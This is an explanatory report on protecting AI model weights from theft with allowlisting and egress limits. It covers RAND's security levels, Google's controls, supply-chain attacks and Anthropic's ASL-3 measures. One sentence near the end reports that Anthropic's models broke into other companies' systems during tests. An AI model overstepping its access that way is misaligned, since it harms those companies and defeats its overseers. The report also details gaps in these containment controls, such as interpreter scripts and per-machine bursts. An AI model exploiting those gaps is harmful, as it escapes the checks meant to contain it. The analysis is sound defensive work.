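# Application allowlisting and outbound traffic limits as protection against theft of AI model weights

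## Model weights, how they can be stolen, and the two controls

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use them in the very long series of multiplications and additions that produces each answer. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on guarded servers and sell access to the models. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model elsewhere, without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. Exfiltration is the removal of data from a protected system without permission. Two defences against it are application allowlisting, which lets a machine run only programs on an approved list, and egress limits, which cap how fast or how much data can leave the system that holds the weights.

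Most of the subject's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND concentrated on the weights because they condense the data, the research and the large amount of computing that go into a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability). It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, costs that a thief avoids paying. Running a stolen model still takes computing power, and RAND put the cost of that at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief also needs to know the architecture, which is how the model's layers fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

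The developer also cannot take back or disable a stolen file the way it can revoke a password or close an account. Copying leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed for a long time. If one copy reaches a public file-sharing network, guarding the remaining copies no longer achieves anything.

What gives the defender a chance is that the file is big. Its size follows from simple arithmetic:

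size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A parameter is one learned number. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each fills 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte (TB). At 16 bits the same model takes 2 TB, and at 4 bits it takes 500 gigabytes (GB). Engineers routinely shrink models by rounding every weight to fewer bits, a technique called quantisation, and a 4-bit copy still performs decently. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that a thief will take the 4-bit version, whatever precision they use themselves. RAND also noted that many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide the work among partly separate sub-networks, so even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous if stolen. It suggested treating the effective size as at most a tenth of the actual size, which for a 2 TB file is at most 200 GB.

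Even 200 GB is a lot of data compared with an AI developer's other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, points out that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, whereas its research ideas are in code, documents and people's heads and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

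### Three steps of a theft

To steal weights over the network, an intruder gets code to run on a machine inside the developer's network, uses that code to reach the weights, and sends them out.

Allowlisting mainly restricts which programs an intruder can run. When somebody starts a program, the operating system checks it against the list, usually by the publisher's digital signature or by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If nothing matches, the program does not start. This is called a default-deny rule. It stops even an intruder's tool that nobody has seen before, which ordinary antivirus software tends to miss because it blocks only what its makers recognise as bad.

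Allowlisting protects much less against misuse of software that is already on the list. According to RAND, attackers can run unauthorised code by misusing existing programs, without bringing in a new one. An interpreter such as Python, which runs other code written as text, is an obvious worry because approving it does little to limit the scripts it will run. An employee with legitimate access to the weights may not need an unapproved program to steal them.

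Egress limits restrict a thief's ability to send the weights out. A bandwidth limit caps the transfer rate, in bits or bytes per second, and a volume limit caps the total over a day, a month or a year. A steady bandwidth limit also limits volume (rate multiplied by time), but a volume limit does not cap the rate, because a month's allowance can be sent in one burst. Both have the advantage of working the same way whoever the thief is and however they got in, so they constrain a dishonest researcher and a foreign intelligence service with an unknown software flaw alike. But the limits cover only the connections they are applied to, so they do not stop someone from carrying out a disk.

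Between these two steps, the attacker must reach the weights. Most of the protection at that point comes from other defences: access rights, encryption, and narrow interfaces that let people use a model without being able to read its file.

A developer can enforce either control in two ways. Network-level enforcement relies on configurable software in firewalls, proxies, switches or the computers themselves. For example, a firewall rule can allow inference servers, which hold the weights and produce the model's answers, to connect only to a short list of addresses. Such a rule costs little and an administrator can change it in a minute, but so can an intruder who has acquired the administrator's rights. Hardware-level enforcement relies on the physical properties of a chip, link or device, which software on the server cannot alter. RAND's example is a cable of limited bandwidth. An intruder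 cannot make the cable faster with commands on the server, but the developer cannot easily increase its speed when more bandwidth is needed.

### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and drew up a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and, at the far end, military takeover. It then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", which it defined by people, time and money:

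- OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000.
- OC2 is a competent professional with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3 is a team of ten with several months and up to $1 million. The class also includes insiders, who have far less money but start from inside.
- OC4 is a hundred specialists with a year and up to $10 million, about the scale of a standard operation by a leading state.
- OC5 is a thousand people with years to spend and up to $1 billion, which only the most capable states can mount, and only for their top priorities.

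Each of the five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one of these classes. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 attacker. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research ideas.) For each level, RAND proposed a benchmark, the set of measures it judged to be roughly the minimum. Each benchmark includes all the measures for the levels below. RAND stressed that the benchmarks are an aid to calibration, not a certification standard.

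| Level | Approved software | Interfaces to the weights | Outbound data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it | Access control and an access log | No cap; a commercial firewall, and trust in staff to keep sensitive data on company systems |
| SL2 | Review the security of vendors and suppliers | Weights on servers only; access for relevant staff, from the internal network, with hardware keys | No cap; no unencrypted weights on public channels; tracking of internal copies |
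| SL3 | Inventory of all software; blocklist of known problem programs | Software interfaces that resist copying, or an isolated room | Cap on users who run their own code on the weights, for example under 1% of the weights' size a year |
| SL4 | Strict allowlisting, with a security review of each program | Simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code | Hardware-enforced cap on all connections together, for example 5% of the weights' size a year |
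| SL5 | Only software built in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Weights on an isolated network, or inside tamperproof devices that cannot output them | At most 50 GB a month from the isolated network, by all routes together |

Both controls become strict at SL4, where the assumed attacker is a state. Up to SL3, the software rule is a blocklist, which allows everything except known threats. At SL4 it becomes default-deny, which blocks everything not explicitly approved. Hardware, rather than software, then enforces the cap on outbound data, and the cap applies to every connection instead of only some users. RAND's reason is that defenders at this level should no longer trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical junctions.

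Allowlisting is hardest to apply on the systems that hold the weights. RAND expected that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because each depends on so much other software, and that securing or replacing them would take very significant effort. Its benchmark also allows a program onto the list without the full review when there is "an important business need", which a busy AI company will easily find.

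Under the SL3 rules on interfaces, nobody, however trusted, may read the weights file directly. Staff can use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that takes in text and returns only the model's next token. They can also run any code they like in an environment that caps the output, or work freely in a room that has no outside connections and that no storage device may enter or leave. Certifying functions takes care, because even a function that returns a single weight per request would let someone copy the whole file by calling it repeatedly. RAND would also limit access to 100 people for the capped environment, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for making copies.

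For a 1 TB model, a cap of 1% a year allows 10 GB to leave. But RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with perhaps fifty accounts. Together, those quotas allow 600 GB a year, which is more than a complete 4-bit copy of the model. The quota therefore protects well against one dishonest researcher but poorly against an intruder who has taken over the system that manages the accounts.

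The SL4 limit is much tighter. Five per cent of 1 TB is 50 GB a year, or about 13,000 bits per second across all connections, which is slower than a dial-up modem of the mid-1990s. That is some 400 tokens of plain text per second. A research machine could work within this limit, but a data centre serving a popular chatbot would have to divide its servers into many separately capped units, each with its own copy of the weights. RAND's scheme allows such units, though RAND conceded that setting the threshold properly needs more research.

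SL5 is stricter than SL4, although its limit of 50 GB a month looks more generous than the SL4 cap. The SL5 limit covers discs and paper as well as cables, several people must approve each extraction, and the SL4 cap on network connections still applies.

RAND reported a "heated debate" among its experts over limits of this kind. Some thought them extremely useful and believed they need not get in the way of legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming that work. Judging by the arithmetic, both groups may have been right about different machines. The experts largely agreed on what to do at SL1 and SL2. At the highest levels, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures already suffice against any attacker to the view that no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself held that SL5 was not achievable in 2024. In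 a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, wrote that the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states, and listed air-gapped access (work on machines with no outside connection) and throughput limits among the things to build.

### The leaks so far

RAND's report cites two irreversible leaks of leading models, though it treats only one as indisputable. Neither model appears to have leaked through its developer's own network.

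The first was LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta let approved researchers download the weights rather than offering the model as a chatbot. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that on 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a link to the full model on the forum 4chan. The files spread over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down. Two US senators then wrote to Meta's chief executive to complain that the safeguards had been minimal and that the model would now always be available to bad actors. Their letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), asked whether Meta had considered offering researchers access through an online interface, or a sandbox on its own machines. Neither account names the person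 who uploaded the files or mentions a break-in, which would hardly have been necessary when so many researchers had legitimate copies.

The Mistral case is clearer, because the company explained it. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users soon noticed that it performed unusually well, coming close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, who said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. The watermark did not stop the copying, and the model still performed well despite the quantisation. If the "70b" stands for 70 billion parameters, as such labels usually do, a 4-bit copy comes to 35 GB, which fits on a memory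 stick. RAND warned that rate limits may no longer be workable if models this small ever become dangerous.

Neither an allowlist nor an outbound traffic cap on Meta's or Mistral's servers would have prevented the leaks, because both came from copies that the companies had deliberately shared with outsiders.

No theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed since then, though two later episodes could be mistaken for weight theft. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected companies. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that they got in using the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic and information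 from a data leak at the start-up Mercor. Neither outlet reported that anyone had copied the weights. The group was using the model where it was already running, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

The other episode concerns distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack vectors, but the weight file never moves. The stronger model's ordinary output goes to accounts that look like customers, and a traffic limit that blocked it would also block real customers.

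The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

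## Application allowlisting at Google, and attacks through approved software

An organisation that sets up an allowlist has to decide how its machines will recognise approved programs and who will keep the list up to date. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-167, describes two ways to draw up the first list. Whitelisting is an older name for allowlisting. The maker of the allowlisting product can supply details of well-known programs, to which the organisation adds its in-house software. Or the organisation can scan a newly installed machine that no employee has used and approve everything on it. The machine has to be clean, because the scan would also approve any malware on it.

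The organisation then tests the list in audit mode, which lets every program start but logs the unlisted ones. It uses the log to find legitimate programs that it forgot to list. Afterwards, it enforces the list in stages, blocking unlisted programs.

Updates are a constant problem because a patched file has a new hash, so a strict list blocks it as unknown. Many products automatically approve whatever is installed by an updater the administrator has marked as trusted, such as the company's patch-management software. This saves a lot of work, but an intruder who takes over the updater can use it to get other programs approved.

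Sedgewick and colleagues thought allowlisting was most practical on centrally managed machines with a consistent workload, and warned that it needs dedicated staff. By that standard, an AI developer's inference servers are very suitable because they run the same few programs all day, while its researchers' computers are very unsuitable because they may run code written that same day.

### Santa on the laptops

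Google has built one allowlisting system for its employees' laptops and another for its servers. The laptop system, Santa, controls which programs run on Macs. Laptops are unlikely to contain frontier weights, but they hold the passwords and keys that employees use to access the servers.

Santa began at Google in 2014 as a side project, and Google released the code to the public. It is named Santa because it tracks which software is naughty or nice. Santa's original creators founded North Pole Security, which started its own version in 2024 and now maintains the program. Google has directed users to that version since 2025, though the two companies are not affiliated.

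*Santa Leaves The Kernel* (Mooney, 2020) traces a program launch through Santa's code. When an employee opens a newly downloaded program, macOS holds the launch and sends Santa an authorisation request with a deadline. Santa's background service computes the file's hash, reads the certificate behind its digital signature and compares both with its rules. It replies "allow" or "deny", and macOS starts or blocks the program accordingly. If the service hangs, a timer sends "deny" two seconds before the deadline, so that a malfunction doesn't let programs through. Santa also keeps a record of programs it has allowed, which makes later launches quicker.

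North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization* explains that Santa checks five kinds of rule in a fixed order, from narrowest to broadest, and applies the first one that matches.

| Rule identifies a program by | What it covers | Upkeep | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code directory hash (a fingerprint of the signed code) | One signed build | A new rule for every update | An old build with known flaws, until someone deletes its rule |
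| File hash | One exact file | A new rule for every update | The same |
| Signing ID | One app from one developer, in every version | None for ordinary updates | Old, flawed versions, and any malicious update with a genuine signature |
| Signing certificate | Everything signed with that certificate | A new rule when the developer changes certificate | The developer's other programs, and malware if a thief gets the certificate's private key |
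| Team ID | Everything from one Apple developer account | Very little | The developer's whole output, wanted or not |

Developers choose their own signing IDs, so two companies could pick the same one. Santa therefore combines the signing ID with the team ID, a ten-character code that Apple issues to each developer account.

Hashes are the most exact identifiers, but they take the most work to maintain. Legitimate software stops working after an update if nobody adds the new hashes, and versions with known security holes stay approved if nobody removes the old ones. Rules based on the developer's identity avoid most of this work, but Sedgewick and colleagues pointed out that such rules also allow outdated versions and products the organisation may not want. They considered a combination of signatures and hashes the most accurate choice, though it requires significant maintenance. A file's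 name or location is much weaker evidence, because an intruder can give a malicious file a harmless-looking name or put it in an approved folder that lacks strict access controls.

The fixed order lets an administrator combine broad and narrow rules. For example, a company can approve all of a developer's software by team ID but block the developer's cloud-storage app by signing ID, which removes one easy way to send files out. Santa does not check whether a certificate has expired or its owner has revoked it. macOS has its own protections against revoked certificates, but someone still has to delete the Santa rule.

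If no rule matches a program, Santa checks a few general settings, such as blocked folders, and then falls back on its mode. In Monitor mode, the default, Santa logs the unknown program and lets it run, while in Lockdown mode Santa blocks it. Monitor mode therefore works as a blocklist, with logs that help investigators afterwards but do not stop an intruder's new tool. Only Lockdown mode provides the default-deny protection that RAND's SL4 requires.

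Lockdown is hard on programmers because each time they compile their code, they create a new file that no rule covers. Santa's makers added a special rule for compilers to solve this. Any program that an approved compiler writes automatically gets its own rule, valid for six months and only on that machine. A blocked developer can also request a few minutes in Monitor mode if company policy permits it. A separate mode, Standalone, holds each unknown program until the user approves it with a fingerprint, a password or a security key.

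These concessions make Lockdown bearable, but each gives up some protection. Anyone who can run the approved compiler can produce an approved program, and a user fooled by a fake download may well approve it with a fingerprint. North Pole Security advertises that the compiler rule and Standalone mode let engineering teams work in Lockdown without slowing down. That is plausible, but the company sells a service for managing Santa. In *Santa*, its own description of the program, the company says more modestly that the aim is to help "protect users from themselves", as one defence among several.

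### Reviewed code on the servers

On its production servers, Google checks both a program's finished file and where its code came from. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, a Google technical paper last updated in May 2024, explains the process. Borg is the system that distributes hundreds of thousands of jobs across Google's data centres.

Before new code can access sensitive data, at least one engineer other than its author must review and approve it. Google's build system, which is isolated from the employees who use it, then compiles the program from the stored source code. It also issues a signed record, called provenance, that lists the source files, outside components and settings used in the build, along with the hash of the compiled program. The program goes into a container, which packages it with everything it needs to run. Borg runs the container as a job under a service identity,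 an account that belongs to a service rather than a person.

The allowlisting check takes place when a job requests its identity, a cryptographic certificate that proves to other services, including those that store data, that the job may use them. Borg's central controller issues the certificate only after Binary Authorization has checked the job against the policy for its service. By default, the policy requires that the code came from a defined place in Google's repository and that Google can trace the container back to human-readable source. The job's settings, including command-line options, need the same review as the code. If the job fails the check, Borg does not start it. At least once a day, another check looks for running jobs that no longer comply and notifies the service's owners.

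The process constrains insiders because it applies even to people who are authorized to start jobs. An engineer who runs a service cannot write a program that copies out its data and launch it under the service's identity, because a colleague would first have to approve the code. The engineer also cannot loosen the policy alone, because policy changes need review too. A dishonest engineer, or an outsider who has stolen an engineer's password, would need an accomplice or would have to hide the harmful code well enough to fool the reviewer. On a server with an ordinary allowlist, by contrast, the administrator who maintains the list can add any program to it.

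Google's paper is about user data, but the requirement also covers service identities with access to "any other sensitive information". Model weights would fit that description, and the same reasoning applies to them.

One of several exceptions lets an engineer set a flag in an emergency to skip the check and run unreviewed code. Binary Authorization then saves a snapshot of the code with the engineer's written reason, and alerts the central security team and the service's owners. The alert would probably identify a thief, though perhaps too late. Sending a 1 TB file over an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. A limit on outbound traffic would give the security team more time to respond.

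Google also grants rare exceptions to particular services, which can include turning the check off altogether, and it often reviews changes by outside open-source developers less thoroughly than its own. The most important exception for AI is for code that people constantly rewrite. Google says in its paper that "iterative development of machine learning code" does not suit human review before deployment, and mentions "alternative controls" without specifying them. At an AI developer, this exception could cover a large part of the code that handles the weights.

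Google was still using Binary Authorization in November 2025, when Lees and Chuvakin (2025) of Google Cloud presented it as the company's way of verifying where its code comes from. Google has also put the main ideas into an open specification, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, so other companies can copy them. This is easier for a company already set up like Google, which says it benefited from having most teams on a single code repository, review process and build system before it started.

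Santa and Binary Authorization both enforce their rules in software, though some newer chips can make a comparable check of the code in hardware.

### What an approved interpreter lets in

Santa checks a compiled program when it starts, not the files the program reads afterwards, so it approves the Python interpreter but does not check the script. North Pole Security's *Known limitations* describes this gap. Santa's developers decided that controlling scripts was not worth the administrative work, and blocking scripts might break applications that generate temporary ones. Santa also does not check libraries, the pieces of compiled code that a program loads while running, though other macOS protections usually cover those.

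This is also true of some other allowlisting products. Sedgewick and colleagues found that some products can approve individual scripts, whereas others can only allow or block a whole scripting language, generally by blocking its interpreter. They also noted that most products check files in storage but not whether an attacker has altered a program in memory.

AI researchers do most of their work in Python, so a company cannot block it on their laptops as it might on an accountant's. AI agents now write a growing share of the code, and an agent can write and run dozens of scripts while its user is away. These scripts all run through the same approved interpreter, usually with the user's access rights, so a list of approved programs cannot block a script that copies the weights while allowing one that trains a model.

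The gap is smaller on Google's servers. Scripts inside a container go through the same review and build process as compiled code, so approval covers the whole package. That protection weakens if the job fetches or accepts more code after it starts, as machines for experiments are meant to do.

An allowlist on a research machine still blocks ready-made compiled malware and limits an intruder to the tools already installed. This may be enough against the amateurs and ordinary criminals in RAND's attacker categories, but it would hardly hinder a capable state's hackers or a researcher who writes Python professionally.

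### Malicious code in approved software

An allowlist also relies on approved software being what its maker intended. In 2020 this was not true of Orion, a SolarWinds program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks.

GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), from the US Congress's audit office, gives the official chronology. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019 and first inserted harmless test code into Orion. In February 2020 it began adding malicious code to a file that SolarWinds then included in several updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. Once installed, the code stayed inactive for about two weeks, then gathered information and contacted the attackers' servers. A security company discovered the campaign only in November 2020.

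The malicious file was signed with SolarWinds' legitimate certificate, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* suggests that the attackers probably inserted their code before the last stages of the build, so SolarWinds signed it along with the rest. An allowlist would therefore have approved the file whether it identified software by developer, certificate or hash, because the developer and certificate were correct and the hash was that of a genuine SolarWinds update.

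SolarWinds (2020) told the US financial regulator that it had alerted about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version. It later estimated that the attackers had broken into fewer than 100 customers, and a US official told GAO that nine federal agencies were among the victims. The attackers had a way into thousands of networks and chose the few with the most valuable intelligence, so they would presumably have chosen a leading AI developer too.

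Limits on outbound connections could have helped where allowlisting did not. The attackers could not use the malicious code until it connected to their servers, and a network-monitoring program seldom needs to contact unfamiliar addresses on the internet. CISA advised organisations rebuilding Orion to cut the machines running it off from the public internet.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, spread through much smaller pieces of software called packages. These are ready-made components that volunteers and companies publish in online registries for programmers to download, and each may bring in dozens more. The largest registry for the programming language JavaScript is npm. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the worm infected over 500 packages. On an infected machine, it searched for credentials, including access tokens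 for the code-hosting site GitHub and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. It sent these to the attacker and also posted them in a public repository. It then used developers' stolen npm credentials to publish infected versions of their packages, which spread it to more machines.

This attack exploited both the interpreter gap and the trust placed in approved software. JavaScript packages, like Python scripts, run through an interpreter, so an allowlist of compiled programs covers the interpreter but not the packages. Volume limits also help little, because a stolen key is only a few dozen characters long. CISA told organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately and to block outbound connections to a web service named in its alert.

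Package compromises reached OpenAI twice in the spring of 2026. The first came through Axios, a JavaScript component with over 100 million downloads a week. SecurityWeek reported that attackers took over the npm account of a lead maintainer in late March and published two malicious versions, which were available for only a few hours. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that on 31 March, the automated process that signs its Mac apps, including ChatGPT, downloaded and ran one of these versions. The process had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI concluded from the timing of the steps that the malware had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

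OpenAI traced the incident to two settings. The process accepted whatever version had a certain label, when it should have specified one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages, so it could accept a release within minutes of publication.

OpenAI was still correcting such settings across the company when the next attack came in May. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack*, a relative of Shai-Hulud infected 84 versions of packages from TanStack, another JavaScript project. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from the internal code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI had to replace the signing certificates for its apps, which were also in those repositories. The two devices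 had not yet received the new configuration, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

OpenAI found no evidence in either case that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, and it did not mention weights in either account. These are the company's own findings, though it hired an outside forensics firm both times. The incidents show that attackers can get code to run inside a leading AI developer, the first step of a theft, without targeting that developer. Malware signed with OpenAI's certificate could also have passed as OpenAI software on any machine whose allowlist approved everything from the company. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop anyone from registering new software under the old certificates, so macOS would have blocked such a program by default.

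### Closing the gaps, and what it costs researchers

The most direct way to address the interpreter gap is to apply rules to scripts. A company can use a product that approves each script individually, or remove the interpreter from machines that do not need it. Removing the interpreter makes sense for an inference server if the serving software runs without it. Approving each script would be very disruptive for researchers, who may edit the same file forty times a day and would need a new approval each time.

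Santa offers something in between. Its rules can depend on the options used to start a program, so an administrator can allow a tool but forbid a dangerous setting. Recent versions can also label a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and everything it starts, and apply stricter rules to labelled programs. Santa cannot store the results of such checks for reuse, so they can slow down a machine that constantly launches programs. Labelling also requires the company's management service. The rules may have access to a script's name but not its contents. They can stop an agent from launching a file-transfer program, but not from writing a few lines of Python that do the same job.

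Signed containers close more of the gap. If a machine runs only containers built from recorded source code by a trusted build system, every script on it has a known origin. Google's kind of full review means waiting for a colleague before each run, which is unworkable for an experiment that changes every ten minutes, though tolerable for a service that changes weekly. A lighter version, which Google permits for some services without sensitive data, keeps the record but doesn't require review. The researcher then waits only for the build, and investigators can later see exactly what ran, but nothing stops a malicious script from running the first time.

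Signatures also do not show whether the account's owner was in control of it at the time of signing. Adventures in Nodeland, a programming newsletter, pointed out that the Axios attacker had taken over the maintainer's logged-in session. A signed record of origin would have named the real maintainer, so anyone who checked it would have been falsely reassured.

Delaying package updates works well against that kind of attack. A minimum release age makes the download tool refuse any version newer than a set age, such as three days. The malicious Axios versions were removed within hours, so even a one-day delay would have kept them out. The delay only helps if someone else finds the problem in the meantime, so a delay of a few days would not have stopped the SolarWinds update, which went undetected for about eight months.

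Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. CISA gave Orion's users the opposite advice, to install all updates within 48 hours of release, which is sensible for a program that attackers are known to target. A company can exempt urgent fixes from the delay, but then someone has to decide which ones are urgent. A smaller inconvenience is that researchers cannot use a new feature or bug fix on the day it comes out. Pinning each package to an exact version, which CISA recommended after Shai-Hulud, has a similar drawback, because someone must test and approve each newer version.

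Management tools, however, can make software easier to approve. North Pole Security sells package rules that automatically update an allowlist for npm and other registries, so that developers "never get blocked". Without a delay or some other check, such a rule could approve a poisoned release as quickly as a good one. The company also lets colleagues vote on requests for new software. This spares the security team a backlog, but colleagues who want the same tool are unlikely to be very sceptical of the request.

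Separate machines for experiments avoid much of this conflict. Researchers can run any script and install any package on a machine that has no access to the weights, while the machines that hold the weights run only reviewed code. Google already has a similar policy, under which development jobs without access to sensitive data run with fewer controls. For much everyday work, such as writing a data-processing tool or testing an idea on a small model, the separation requires little beyond extra hardware and the work of moving code between machines.

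Keeping new code away from the weights hinders research far more when an experiment needs the frontier model itself. Researchers who study the model's internal workings or train it further have to run new code close to the weights, and a small substitute model may behave differently. RAND's capped environment is for these cases. Allowlisting does little there, so protecting the weights depends mainly on the limit on outbound data.

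The separation also fails if the experimental machine holds credentials for the protected one. The two devices in the TanStack case were in OpenAI's corporate network, not its production systems, but they could access repositories that contained the certificates for signing its apps.

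## Anthropic's allowlisting and egress limits since 2025

Anthropic has said since May 2025 that it uses both allowlisting and egress limits to protect its weights. It announced them when it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The levels are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, in which the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the 2025 policy, a model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could do this, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution.

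The standard's deployment measures rely mainly on filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Its security measures focus on protecting the weights, because a stolen copy would run without those filters.

### What Anthropic had in place in May 2025

Anthropic said in its announcement that it had more than 100 security controls, many of which followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations. One of these was binary allowlisting, which lets only approved compiled programs run. The fuller report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), says only that allowlisting and Anthropic's monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware" on company devices.

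Another measure was two-party authorization. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who has taken over one employee's account still needs someone else's approval. Anthropic also tightened the review of code changes in its most sensitive repositories, and used Claude to help review the routine ones.

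Anthropic described its egress bandwidth controls as more unusual and experimental. The company seems to have added them fairly late. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of planned ASL-3 measures, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The list includes allowlisting on every endpoint (such as an employee's laptop) and a strict process for approving new software, but no limit on outbound bandwidth.

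In May 2025, Anthropic announced a "preliminary" set of limits on outbound traffic, together with systems that could block traffic when they detected unusual bandwidth use. It hoped to set the limit so low that a thief could hardly get the weights out before being detected, even after breaking into much of the company's network. Anthropic expected to reach that point "over time", which implies that it had not yet done so. It also thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and regarded the limits as preparation for that.

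Anthropic did not publish the limit, either in bytes per second or as a share of the weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would delay a thief by an hour or a month. The company has a reason for secrecy, since a thief who knew the threshold could send data slowly enough to stay below it. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so its controls in general had gaps.

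### How a network-level limit works

Anthropic has since described its egress limits as "network-level", meaning that configurable equipment enforces them. It has not explained the design, but engineers have a fairly standard way to build such limits.

Outbound traffic limits begin with a default-deny firewall at the edge of the protected network. An inference server might need to contact only the gateway that passes answers to customers, a machine that collects logs, and a source of updates.

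To reach anything further away, the server has to go through a proxy, a computer that makes the connection on its behalf. The firewall blocks all other routes, so the company can use the proxy to check each destination, record each transfer and count the bytes.

Limiting servers to approved destinations does not prevent theft through one of those destinations. A large cloud storage provider, for example, may host a company's files and a stranger's files at the same internet address, so a separate rule has to specify which storage accounts the servers may write to.

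The cap on speed is commonly a token bucket. (These tokens are unrelated to the pieces of words that language models process.) The bucket holds at most *b* tokens, each good for sending one byte, and refills at *r* tokens per second until it is full. To send a packet of 1,500 bytes, the equipment removes 1,500 tokens. If there are too few, the packet waits or the equipment discards it. At the start of any period of *t* seconds, the bucket contains at most *b* tokens, and at most *r·t* more arrive during the period. Every byte uses up a token, so:

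bytes sent in time *t* ≤ *b* + *r·t*

The value of *b* sets the largest burst and *r* sets the long-run speed. A bucket is more practical than a flat speed limit because ordinary traffic is uneven. It lets a server that has been quiet for an hour send a large log file at once.

Suppose a bucket holds 10 gigabytes (GB) of tokens and refills at 1 megabyte per second. It is full at noon, when a job sends 6 GB and leaves 4 GB of tokens. Ten minutes later, the bucket has refilled to 4.6 GB, and a second job starts sending 5 GB. The first 4.6 GB go immediately, but the last 0.4 GB must wait 400 seconds for new tokens. The two jobs have then sent 11 GB in 1,000 seconds, the maximum that the formula allows.

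A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter is a 500 GB file. A thief can send the first 10 GB in a burst, but the other 490 GB takes more than five and a half days at 1 megabyte per second, instead of a few minutes on a fast uncapped connection. Encrypting or disguising the file does not help, because the bucket counts bytes without examining them.

The result depends heavily on where the bucket is. If fifty servers each have their own bucket and outbound route, an intruder who controls all of them gets fifty bursts and fifty times the refill rate of a single bucket.

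| Time | Most that can leave through one shared bucket | Most that can leave through fifty separate buckets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10.06 GB | 503 GB |
| 1 hour | 13.6 GB | 680 GB |
| 1 day | 96.4 GB | 4,820 GB |

If each machine has its own bucket, the bursts alone are enough to send out the whole file. A cap on all connections together, as RAND proposed for SL4, is therefore much stronger than the same cap on each machine.

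As with any network-level control, an intruder with administrator rights can loosen these settings, and honest mistakes can do as much damage. Anthropic tests some of its network rules automatically. A February 2026 Anthropic report gives the example of a test that runs when engineers change the infrastructure code and checks that two machines that should not be able to exchange traffic still can't. Outbound restrictions matter for AI models as well as human thieves. Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026, and the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) sent a letter demanding more information.

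### Alarms, and the map of data flows

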